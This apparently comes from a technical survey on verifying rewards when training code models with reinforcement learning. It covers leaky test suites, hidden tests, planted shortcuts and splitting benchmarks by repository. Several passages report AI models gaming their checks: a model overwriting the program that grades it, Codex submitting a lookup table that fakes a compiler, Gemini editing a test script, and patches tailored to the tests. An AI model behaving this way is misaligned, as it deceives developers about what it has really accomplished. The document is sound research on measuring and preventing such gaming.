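The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the true score after training. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted wrong answers only above the correct value, or only below it, accepted half the range of wrong answers that a two-sided verifier did. The true score still ended up lower, probably because the one-sided error trained the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

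Egashira and colleagues also tried using the accurate verifier on some steps. When they used it on one step in ten, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued early. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

With these errors, each success reinforces a habit that works on every question, such as saying "Certainly", whereas a gap in one exercise's tests rewards a wrong answer to that exercise only.

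### Zhang's experiment with leaky tests

In July 2026, Zhang tested what such gaps do to a policy. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the design and the criteria for judging the main results before seeing the data. Zhang trained two versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 250 MBPP exercises. One version was rewarded using the original, leaky tests and the other using the extended suite. Everything else was the same, including the tasks, random seeds and amount of computation. Each version ran for 400 steps with each of five seeds. Zhang then used the extended tests to score both versions on 292 held-out exercises, 128 from MBPP and 164 from another collection.

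The leaky tests passed about 59% of training attempts and the extended tests about 50%, which inflated the reward by 8.37 points. On the held-out exercises, the version trained on the extended tests scored 0.20 points higher. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had fixed in advance. But both versions improved on the original model by only about 2 points, so a true gap of 0.75 points, which the experiment cannot rule out, would be about a third of the improvement from training.

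About 15% of the leaky version's rewarded attempts were false positives. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives against written rules and classified 1,342 of them (47.57%) as truly wrong code. In the rest, the extended tests had rejected acceptable code, used inputs that the exercise did not allow, required a different convention or timed out. The classification was not preregistered, and the figure fell from 68.84% as Zhang found more legitimate reasons not to count rejected programs as wrong. The uncertainty is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because wrong programs cluster in a few exercises.

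Zhang could predict before training which exercises would produce more false positives, meaning rewarded attempts that were wrong. Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This share correlated at 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded attempts during training. On the 77 exercises that the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of all false positives.

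### Selection rather than learning

According to Zhang, training selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new ones. False positives made up about the same share of rewarded attempts throughout, 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. In the exercise with the most persistent error, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on a single trick. Zhang also sampled the untrained models on 11 of the most persistent errors. For 9 of them, the wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'.

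The wrong programs did receive credit. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was a false positive. On exercises where every passing program in the first audit had been wrong, only 14.9% of the groups with both passes and failures contained a correct solution. Yet this credit had little effect on other exercises, plausibly because each gap rewarded a different mistake, and a wrong rule for one list-sorting problem would not apply to reversing a string.

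Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, showed the same pattern in where the false positives fell. Zhang then trained both for 800 steps to see whether the false positives would increase with longer training, and they did not. This is good evidence for the DeepSeek model, but the Llama runs were so noisy that a rise of about four points would have gone undetected more often than not.

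On the 47 held-out exercises with leaky original tests, the first model scored 1.60 points lower after training on the leaky suite, so the leak may harm performance on similar exercises. But the DeepSeek model scored 1.39 points higher after training on the leaky suite. Neither result is reliable enough to settle the question.

These results apply to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing single programs of at most 640 tokens. The models had no repository to search, no test files to edit and no grading script to attack. An agent repairing a large project has many more ways to pass without solving the task, and some, such as finding the published fix, work on thousands of tasks.

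### Runs in which the damage grew

In the Dafny run in Tan's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, the gap between training and held-out reward widened with more training on flawed tasks. The 7-billion-parameter policy reached its best held-out reward, 0.581, at step 430, when its training reward was 0.595. By step 500, training reward had risen to 0.752 and held-out reward had fallen to 0.539. The gap grew from 0.013 to 0.212, mostly because training reward rose. Each training figure covers only the tasks sampled around that step, so some of the jump may be noise.

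The held-out reward was inflated too. Tan read the programs for five held-out tasks and found that some specifications barely constrained the answer. One task, about packing cowbells, required only a non-negative result, and the policy returned 0. Another specification included a helper function that computed the required farm area, and the policy called it. Both proofs were valid, since the programs met their specifications. The held-out tasks had the same defects as the training tasks and rewarded the same tricks, so they could not reveal the problem.

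Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty and for how faithfully the specification expressed the problem, and kept 1,149. In a new run on these tasks, held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 by step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Training reward also fell, so the gap between training and held-out reward did not return, but the policy lost most of its gain. The two runs are hard to compare because both the tasks and the output format had changed.

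The damage can be much larger when the policy can alter the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu and Tang in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that graded it. Its first attempts failed and it went back to solving problems, but later attempts succeeded. By the end it overwrote the grader in 99.9% of rollouts and solved 1.2% of the problems. The model learned to do this most readily when it earned little reward honestly. Wu and Tang then reduced the advantage of rollouts in which the model's internal activity resembled taking a shortcut, which cut the overwriting rate to 24.9% and raised the solve rate to 12.0%.

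A few examples of hacking seen before reinforcement learning can also matter. In work by Khalifa and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarize, six models were first trained to imitate solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models without this imitation training, two learned to hack, and their performance levelled off rather than collapsing.

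Abrich cites *Dose–Response of Verifier Flaws in Synthetic Agentic RL Environments*, an anonymous conference submission in which making half of the training verifiers too permissive lowered true ability by 7 points.

The harm in ordinary coding tasks can be less obvious. *MiMo-V2.6* describes training Xiaomi's smaller model on coding tasks with and without a grading agent. Code audits showed that policies trained without the agent increasingly wrote patches that guessed at what the tests might require. They added branches for interfaces that nobody had requested, exposed extra functions, relaxed input checks, suppressed errors and changed settings specific to the evaluation. Unlike a wrong answer to one MBPP exercise, these habits can help a policy pass the tests on almost any repair task. Xiaomi does not report how common they became.

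Xiaomi's grading agent ranks the passing attempts and gives each a quality factor between 0 and 1. The algorithm multiplies each passing attempt's advantage by its factor, then scales these advantages up to restore their original total. In the earlier group with one correct program and one false positive, both start at +0.75. If the agent gives them factors of 1 and 0.5, their advantages become 0.75 and 0.375. Scaling by 4/3 turns these into +1.0 and +0.5, so the correct program gets twice as much credit as the false positive.

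The method does less on hard tasks, where it is needed most. If the false positive is the only pass, halving its advantage and scaling it back up leaves it at +0.875, unless Xiaomi's cap limits the scaling. The agent can set a reward to zero, but Xiaomi describes this only for attempts that relied on a leaked or outside answer, so a wrong program that the policy wrote itself would keep its reward.

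The Qwen Team instead removed suspect tasks. In *The Verification Horizon*, an agent explores each task's environment and judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Training on only the tasks that passed this filter gave better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro than training on the unfiltered set, and similar results on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that flawed tasks can reduce ability at a larger scale than Zhang studied. But the filter also removes tasks whose tests reject correct work and tasks that nobody could solve from the instructions, so fewer false positives may explain little of the gain. The agent is also not very accurate at judging whether tests match the instructions, with a best F1 score of about 81% against human labels.

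In the same team's run without a behaviour monitor, passes without a flagged shortcut dropped sharply late in training, while the overall pass rate could keep rising. Shortcuts were therefore replacing legitimate passes, though the model may still have been able to solve the tasks legitimately.

### Spread to other behaviour

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learns to hack its reward can become broadly misaligned, misbehaving in situations unrelated to the original hack. Zhang argues that the false positives in MBPP are different because the model was making honest mistakes, not cheating, but did not test whether this difference matters. A low hacking rate may also be misleading. Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi, Jin and Huang in which training with an accurate reward reduced hacking to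 3%, but the model kept the ability to hack.

### Verifiers that change with the policy

The Qwen Team conclude that no fixed reward function stays effective as a policy improves, so developers must keep improving the verifier during training. They argue that a verifier only approximates what people want, and that a stronger policy gets better at satisfying the approximation, including where it differs from the goal.

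Their clearest example comes from web design. A model that judged pages from source code or fixed screenshots rewarded longer style sheets and scripts, and the policy learned to write them. The team replaced it with a judge that opens the page in a browser, clicks and types, and scores what happens. With this judge, scores on test tasks rose further and code length stayed stable. The team likewise keeps adding to the list of shortcuts in its monitor for repair tasks.

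This evidence supports a weaker claim than the team's. Some verifiers stopped working as the policy improved, but Zhang's leaky tests did no measurable extra damage after 800 steps, and a verifier for exact arithmetic needs no updates. The team also appeal to Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide a nontrivial property of program behaviour for every possible program. This does not imply that a policy will find a gap in the tests for a given task. The claim is most convincing for long, open-ended tasks, where the instructions leave much unspecified and the same exploit can work many times.

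Changing the verifier during training also makes progress harder to measure. A 60% pass rate at step 100 and a 60% pass rate at step 400 may come from different checks, so the training curve no longer shows whether the policy has improved. Developers who update the verifier need a second check that stays the same throughout training and never affects the reward.

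## Hidden tests for the same task

The simplest check of this kind is a suite of hidden tests for a task the policy has already attempted.

The method comes from automated program repair. A typical repair tool of the early 2010s tried random edits to a buggy program until one version passed all the tests. For *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues ran two such tools on 778 buggy homework programs from a beginners' course in C. The tools used the instructor's tests to find repairs, and the researchers graded the repairs with a separately generated suite that exercised every branch of a correct solution. The median patch passed all of the instructor's tests but only 75% of the second suite. If a program already passed most tests before the repair, the tools were more likely to break its behaviour than to fix it. The students' own fixes also overfitted to the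 instructor's tests.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the published patches for larger programs from one of these tools, GenProg. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct repairs for only two. Some acceptance tests had checked only that the program exited without an error code, and nearly all the patches that did pass amounted to deleting code. When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again, it found no patches. A later study of four tools, *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021), found that only 13.8% to 41.6% of patches passed an entire independent test suite.

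Language models have the same weakness. For 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Ahmed and colleagues had a model write a patch and, separately, a test based on the issue. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the model's own test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. With GPT-4o, the share was 33.0%. Claude then revised the 220 patches that had failed its own tests, or revised the tests. After this, 22 passed Claude's tests, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests.

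One of these tasks concerns Django's admin site, which displayed JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double. The generated test checked one small dictionary. The revised patch displayed that dictionary correctly but showed an empty placeholder for any value that JSON cannot represent. The hidden tests include such a value and require the site to display it in Python's notation.

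Telling the model only whether its patch passed the generated test, without showing it the test, made little difference. Between 57% and 72% of the newly passing patches still failed the hidden tests, compared with 64% for Claude and 59% for GPT-4o when the model could read the test. Each percentage is based on at most 22 patches, from tasks where the first attempt had failed, so task difficulty accounts for some of the failures. The results are still a reason not to treat a test suite that sets the reward, such as the extended tests in one arm of Zhang's experiment, as an independent check.

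### Single features and combinations

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, turned the comparison into a measurement. For each program, they calculate the gap

Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The benchmark from Zhao and colleagues has 30 tasks, and in each one an agent builds a complete program from a written specification. The reference programs range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. Each visible test covers one feature, while the hidden tests combine features as real users would. For a SQL database, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and a hidden test may require all three in one query. The reference program passes both suites, and Zhao and colleagues intend the hidden tests to require nothing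 beyond the specification.

The agents wrote code, ran the visible tests and revised their programs over many steps. Nearly all the models ended with almost perfect visible scores, so only the hidden tests separated the strong models from the weak ones. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that measures coding ability only indirectly, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores. No model eliminated the gap, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, still had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. More steps did not close the gaps, and the largest ones often grew.

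The gap also grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 28 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

One of the largest gaps between visible and hidden test scores comes from a task to build a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looks up each test program and returns the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written an actual compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table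 because it scored higher on the visible tests. Training with a reward based on those tests would also favor the table.

### Gaps without gaming

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap". They argue that any gap above zero comes from gaming the visible tests, since the hidden tests add no requirements. But an incomplete program can also produce a gap without any gaming, because a test that combines several features is harder to pass than a test of one.

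Suppose an agent honestly writes a program that handles every feature correctly on its own, and any two features work together 95% of the time, independently of the other pairs. All the visible tests pass. A hidden test that combines two features passes 95% of the time, but one that combines four features involves six pairs, so it passes only 0.95⁶, or 74%, of the time. The gap grows from 5 points to 26 although the agent's behavior is the same. Larger programs have more features to combine, so honest incompleteness alone could make the gap grow with size. Better programmers would also have smaller gaps, whether or not they were more honest.

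The agents' programs support this reading. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that did not work together. In one SQL database, each feature had its own handler, but the handlers shared no record of which columns existed. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues accept that this was not deliberate.

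They also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible suite. On the SQL database the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which would fit agents that could do the work but had received no signal to do it. On the C compiler the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved, so the feature combinations in those tasks were probably hard to get right.

The clearest example is a third C compiler, 186,000 lines long, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler's developer used a different set of tests, GCC's "torture" suite.

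| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Codex's earlier, genuine compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Compiler built against the torture suite | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The visible tests played no part in the last program's development, so it cannot have gamed them. Almost all of its gap comes from hidden tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid code, such as a function call with too many arguments. The torture suite never checks this. Zhao and colleagues count the result as reward hacking under human guidance, but "untested behaviour" describes it better. The gap is also a poor way to rank programs. In the table, Codex's unfinished compiler has a smaller gap than the supervised one, which passes almost twice as many hidden tests. On this task, some programs that did not work at all had a gap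 of zero.

### Shortcuts that pass both suites

Hidden tests can also miss a shortcut. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and let the agents read and edit the rest. In three cases Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, wrote a heuristic that passed both the visible and hidden tests but did not solve the problem in general. A typical heuristic solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed answer, such as 0, for large ones.

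The hidden tests were a random part of the original suite, so they had the same gaps as the visible ones. If 0 is the right answer to nearly every large input in the suite, it will be right for nearly every large input in both the visible and hidden tests. Hidden tests from a different source, like the generated suite that Smith and colleagues used, are less likely to share a gap, although stronger attackers would presumably find gaps in those too.

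Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers classified seven as reward hacking, three as heuristics and four as honest attempts. Three of the honest attempts were too slow and one missed an edge case. Each failed only one hidden test, so the number of hidden tests a program fails is more informative than whether it fails any. Five of the seven hacks were on problems whose tests rejected valid answers, so an honest program sometimes had almost no chance of passing.

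In another run, Google's Gemini edited the test script but also submitted a correct program. Gabor and colleagues counted the edit as reward hacking, and no hidden test could have detected it.

A language model that read the problem and the submitted program worked better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest program and missed no known shortcut. But the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases. The reviewers also looked mainly at submissions that a judge or a test had flagged, so they could easily have overlooked a shortcut that escaped every method.

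### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can control what the shortcut is by planting it themselves. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) does this in tasks where an agent builds a model to predict a value from a table of data, rather than repairing code. In one task, many rows belong to the same user or device, and each has its own offset that the other columns do not reveal. The same users appear in the training data and the public test set, so the agent can look up the offset instead of predicting the value. The hidden set contains only new users, so the lookup is useless there.

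Language models then labelled each run as reward hacking or not. In the tasks that involve predicting a number, the median error was 1.005 higher on the hidden set than on the public one for hacked runs, and 0.012 higher for other runs. In the task that involves predicting a category, accuracy was 25 points lower on the hidden set for hacked runs and 0.5 points lower for other runs.

This clean separation is partly circular. The judges saw the hidden scores, and their instructions allowed them to label a run as hacking because of the gap itself. Prasad and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as a coherence check, not independent validation. About 70% of the runs labelled honest also did slightly worse on the hidden set, so a small gap is normal for honest work.

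### Keeping the grade apart from the reward

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) bases the final grade on the benchmark's own tests of function and security, and keeps those tests out of every signal that the model could learn from. The paper's own signal comes from a checker called FALCON. An attacker model writes scripts that call the new code with hostile inputs, without stating what the result should be. FALCON discards scripts that fake a violation, runs the rest, and searches the record of each run for harm, such as the attacker's text reaching a system command.

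The first experiment involved no training. GPT-5.4 mini revised its programs for 119 tasks in up to five rounds, with feedback from one of four signals.

| Feedback signal | Rise in programs that the signal accepts (points) | Rise in programs that pass the hidden tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL, which searches source code for dangerous patterns | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Language model that reads the source code | 16.0 | 0 |
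| Security tests written by a model, with expected results | 11.8 | −1.7 |

All four signals showed progress, but the progress on the last two was not real. Without the hidden tests, the language model would have looked three times as useful as CodeQL. One likely reason is that source code is hard to judge. On inputs with known answers, GPT-5.2 was right 88% of the time when it read a record of the program running and 61% of the time when it read the source.

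Le and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, basing half of each reward on unit tests and half on a security signal. They trained on 655 tasks and graded each policy by the share of 164 other tasks for which its program passed the benchmark's tests of both function and security.

| Security half of the reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
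| REAL, a static analyser | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| SecCodePRM, a learned scoring model | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| Average of REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.01% | 56.89% |
| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| Average of FALCON and one of the other two | 51.95% and 57.25% | 70.87% and 77.26% |

Every policy increased its own training reward. With the smaller model, though, the grade eventually fell while the rewards from REAL and SecCodePRM kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the decline.

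To save computation, FALCON's attacker wrote its scripts once, after reading the untrained model's programs, and reused them throughout training. Le and colleagues warn that a policy may specialize against this fixed set. The reward also counts a program as secure unless a script demonstrates a violation, so code that the old scripts fail to reach gets full credit. The grade, unlike the reward, does not depend on those scripts, so the higher scores cannot come from evading them.

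The grade uses different tasks and tests from the reward, which makes a falling score harder to explain. The policy may have learned to exploit errors in the security signal, or it may have memorized solutions to the training tasks. Also grading the training tasks with their unused security tests would help distinguish these explanations, because exploiting the signal would lower the score on both sets of tasks, while memorizing would lower it only on the new ones.

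Even a perfect hidden test suite cannot show whether a skill carries over to another project. A policy that has learned only patterns specific to Django's codebase may fix Django issues correctly and get the same score as one that can trace bugs in any project.

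## Held-out repositories

A policy's score on new issues from a repository it trained on can rise even if it gets no better at finding its way around unfamiliar code. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a policy on 184 tasks from a single web framework, with eight attempts at each. When the task is to patch the repository, the policy works in the same codebase almost 1,500 times in one pass through that data. It can learn which directory holds the database code, the maintainers' naming conventions, which command runs the relevant tests, and how the maintainers usually fix a certain kind of bug.

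This knowledge is a real improvement for a developer who wants the policy to maintain that one framework, but most claims about coding ability also cover other codebases.

### The same repository under other names

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much agents depend on familiarity with a repository. Its system, SchrodingerRepo, can rewrite a repository in four ways just before the agent enters it, changing how the program looks but not how it behaves.

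The mildest change is to have a language model reword the issue while another model checks that no requirement is missing. The system can also rename the project's own files, modules, classes and functions. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, with "Ledger" replacing "Query" in every other name too. The names in the real code don't change. A translator puts the new names into whatever the agent reads and restores the original names in the agent's commands before they run. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same.

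The other two changes affect the code itself. One shuffles the functions and classes within a file, as far as the dependencies between them allow. In the other, a model rewrites the code around the bug but leaves the bug in place. Chen and colleagues kept a shuffled or rewritten version only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed. To save computation, they made these two changes only in files that the reference fix modifies. They ran each task in three differently rewritten versions and averaged the results.

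| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the original SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Change after rewording the issue (points) | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Change after renaming | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Change after shuffling files | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Change after rewriting code near the bug | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| Change after all four | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |
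| Average actions per task, original → all four | 20 → 33 | 11 → 20 | 46 → 100 |

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%. Its drop is not comparable with the others because it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence that models had seen them before. Renaming caused most of the decline, while rewording the issue caused almost none. For the two models whose actions Chen and colleagues break down, more than 80% of the extra actions were spent exploring the repository rather than editing or testing.

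On one Django task, familiarity with the original repository let the agent submit a patch after 37 actions, compared with 217 for the same patch in the rewritten repository. A user had written a custom `get_FOO_display()` method, and Django overwrote it with a generated one. In the original repository, the agent searched the models directory for names of that form, opened the right file and saw the line that installs the generated method without checking for an existing one. In the rewritten repository, it listed directories, searched source and test files, and read configuration files before it was sure it had found the equivalent code.

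Renaming could also make a task harder for someone who has never seen the project. A newcomer can guess what a `QuerySet` does but will get little from `LedgerSuite`. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds recent issues. The tasks were newer than GPT-5.4 mini, the only model tested here. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the rewriting.

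The equal pass rates are weaker evidence than they look. On SWE-bench Verified, the rewriting reduced this model's successes by about a quarter. The same drop on the newer tasks would be only four or five of the 19 successes, a difference that chance alone could hide. The action counts are stronger evidence. The rewriting made the model take 76% more actions on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% more on the newer tasks. The increase was also larger in old, widely used projects than in others. Lost familiarity therefore probably explains much of the drop on SWE-bench Verified, though one model and 19 successes are too little data to tell how much.

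### Building the split

To measure skill on unfamiliar code, a developer has to assign whole projects, rather than individual tasks, to training or evaluation. Separating projects by name is not enough, because code moves between projects in several ways. The last two rows of the table apply to security tasks.

| Link between tasks | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Same project under another name, or a fork | The command-line tool jq moved from one GitHub account to another | Follow redirects and compare the oldest commits |
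| Vendored copy, meaning a copy of one project inside another | The package installer pip contains a copy of Requests, an HTTP library | Compare file contents, ignoring comments and spacing |
| Shared upstream code | Seaborn draws its charts with Matplotlib | Read the dependency lists |
| Near-duplicate fix | One repair applied to both a project and its fork | Compare reference fixes after replacing names with placeholders |
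| Shared fuzzing harness | Two bugs that the same test program can reach | Compare the harness code |
| Sibling bug | The same missing check in two branches of a decoder | Run the training PoCs on the held-out programs |

The developer can group projects that are linked, directly or through other projects, and keep each group on one side of the split. If project A is a fork of B, and C contains a copy of B, all three belong together, although A and C have no direct link. This rule fails if every dependency counts as a link, because most scientific Python projects depend on NumPy and would end up in one very large group. A workable compromise is to count a dependency only when the upstream project also supplies tasks, and to report results for the remaining borderline projects separately.

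Near-duplicates are easy to miss even when a developer looks for them. Ma and colleagues also used DafnyBench, a collection of programs in the Dafny language. To keep similar programs on the same side of the split, they gave each program a group label computed from its file path and the signature of its specification. All 782 programs received different labels. Because the label included the file path, the procedure could not have detected copies of a program in different files.

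In security tasks, the harness matters as much as the project. A *fuzzing harness* is a small program that passes the fuzzer's input to the library under test. It determines which functions an input can reach, and often what the first few bytes of the input mean. A policy that has learned how to get inputs through a harness can reuse that knowledge on every bug reachable through it. Projects also embed each other's parsers. The PDF viewer MuPDF includes a copy of HarfBuzz, for example, so the same HarfBuzz bug can appear in two projects that look unrelated.

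Sibling bugs come from the same mistake made in several places. For example, the rawspeed developers needed two commits to add one missing check to both branches of their decoder. If a benchmark turned each commit into a task, almost the same input could solve both. Running every training PoC against the held-out programs would find many such pairs without anyone reading the code. A crash in the expected function would mean that the two tasks belong in the same split.

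### What developers do in practice

The least strict practice is to exclude only the evaluation tasks from training, as Mohsin and colleagues did for most of their held-out issues. This prevents the policy from memorizing answers to those issues during training, but it can still use everything else it learned about the projects.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) instead divided 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories into three sets with no repository in common.

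| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Code | Tasks | GPT-5 (high) | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Public | Published | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private, bought from startups | Private | 15.7% | 9.1% |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Public | Private | – | – |

No repository supplies more than 100 tasks, so knowing one project very well can help a policy on at most about 14% of the public set. In SWE-bench Verified, Django supplies 231 of the 500 tasks.

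Both models did far worse on the startups' code, and GPT-5, which was slightly behind on the public set, was clearly ahead on the commercial one. Familiarity with the public code may explain part of the gap, but the startups' code could also be harder. Deng and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that enterprise codebases are difficult to navigate. The two sets contain different tasks from different kinds of company. The scores also come from finished models, so they don't measure what any one stage of training added.

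The 858 held-out tasks would make a better comparison because Deng and colleagues built them to resemble the public set. They published no scores on these tasks in 2025, reserving them to check whether models overfit the public set. The change in scores over time would be informative. If successive models gained 20 points on the public set and 5 on the held-out one, most of the public gain would be specific to the public tasks or their repositories, though part of the difference could come from later commits leaked in the public containers.

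Deng and colleagues chose public repositories with copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source under the same terms. They expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. But the licence doesn't stop a web crawler from collecting the code, and outsiders can't check what the companies left out of their training data. The commercial set has much stronger protection, since the startups never published their code.

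*MindForge* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report an overlap that remains between training and evaluation repositories. The team trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to rebuild command-line programs from the compiled program and its documentation, without seeing the source code. The model learned by imitating 973 attempts by a stronger model, not through reinforcement learning, but the same question of overlap arises. The team compared the 562 training repositories with those behind seven other benchmarks and found five in both, affecting 17 evaluation tasks.

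They list all 17 tasks with the results before and after training. The model failed the three from DeepSWE every time. It solved 11 of the 14 from SWE-bench Multilingual before training and 12 after. One extra task out of 300 adds 0.3 points, and the model gained 5.2 points on that benchmark, so the shared repositories cannot account for the gain.

Their comparison caught jq, even though the training list had it under its old address. But it matched projects only by identity, so it would miss a copy of a training project inside another repository. For one benchmark, they had only package names to compare. Chen, Chang and colleagues also argue that the shared repositories pose little risk because the training tasks hid the source code and the benchmarks ask for different work. But a model that has rebuilt jq from its behaviour has learned what jq is supposed to do, which should help it repair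 jq. The results cover 14 tasks, too few to settle whether the overlap matters.

### A split by repository, worked through

Ma and colleagues replaced the test suite with a program verifier like Dafny's, which covers every possible input. They used SWE-Proof, a benchmark that adds formal specifications to the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The specifications are for Nagini, a verifier for Python. The policy receives the specification and writes a program that satisfies it, together with the annotations that Nagini needs to complete the proof. An incomplete proof earns partial credit:

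s = Ω − 1 × (specification altered) − 3 × (a step assumed without proof) + 2 × (fully verified)

Each condition in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 otherwise, and a program that fails either integrity check cannot receive the final bonus. Ω is the share of the required proof obligations that the program meets, weighted by importance. Suppose a specification contains two guarantees about the result, with a combined weight of 1, and four safety requirements, such as never reading past the end of an array, with a combined weight of 0.5. If the policy proves one guarantee and three safety requirements, Ω is (1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 3/4) / 1.5, or 0.58. A complete proof scores 3. A policy that weakens the specification until the proof succeeds scores at most 0, and one that makes the verifier accept a step without proof scores at most −2.

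This reward closes most of the gaps that test suites leave if the specification is sound. A policy could still learn behaviors that work only on the training projects, and a split by repository can detect this. Ma and colleagues describe the twelve projects without naming them, but the descriptions match the twelve in SWE-bench.

| Projects | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Django | 184 | 47 |
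| SymPy, Sphinx, Matplotlib, scikit-learn, Astropy | 207 | 0 |
| xarray, pytest, Pylint, Requests, Seaborn, Flask | 0 | 62 |
| Total | 391 | 109 |

Django is nearly half the benchmark, and putting all of it on one side would have distorted the split. Dividing it means that 43% of the held-out tasks come from a project the policy trained on. The other 62 tasks aren't entirely independent of the training projects either. Two come from Seaborn, which builds on Matplotlib, a training project. The other ten projects have looser links, such as the use of pytest to run other projects' tests.

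Training raised the share of held-out programs that Nagini verified from 56.3% to 100%, so every program passed, whether its task came from an unseen project or from Django. But Ma and colleagues give the starting score only for the two groups combined, so the gain on unseen projects is unknown. The untrained policy could have been strong on the unseen projects and weak on Django, in which case most of the gain came from Django, the familiar project.

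The 100% is also the best of many results, because Ma and colleagues tested the policy on the held-out tasks every five steps and reported the checkpoint that scored highest. They therefore used the same tasks to choose the model and to measure its ability. Testing the chosen checkpoint once, on a third group of projects, would have avoided this.

The number of tasks behind the score is unclear too. Ma and colleagues write that every evaluation used all 109, but no whole number of successes out of 109 gives 56.3%, or the 87.5% scored by a second version of the policy that trained without a helper model for writing annotations. Both percentages fit 32 tasks (18 and 28 successes) or 96 tasks (54 and 84). If the policy succeeded on 32 out of 32 tasks, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 9%, compared with about 3% for 109 out of 109. Both estimates assume that the tasks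 are independent, but tasks from the same project are not.

Once a policy scores 100% on a test, the test can't distinguish it from a better one. Claude Opus 4.7, without this training, verified 97.3% of the same benchmark's held-out tasks, so the test left little room for improvement. The task also makes little use of the repository. The policy is given a self-contained program and its specification, and has no directories to search. Knowing a project's layout would hardly help, so success on unseen projects is less impressive than it sounds.

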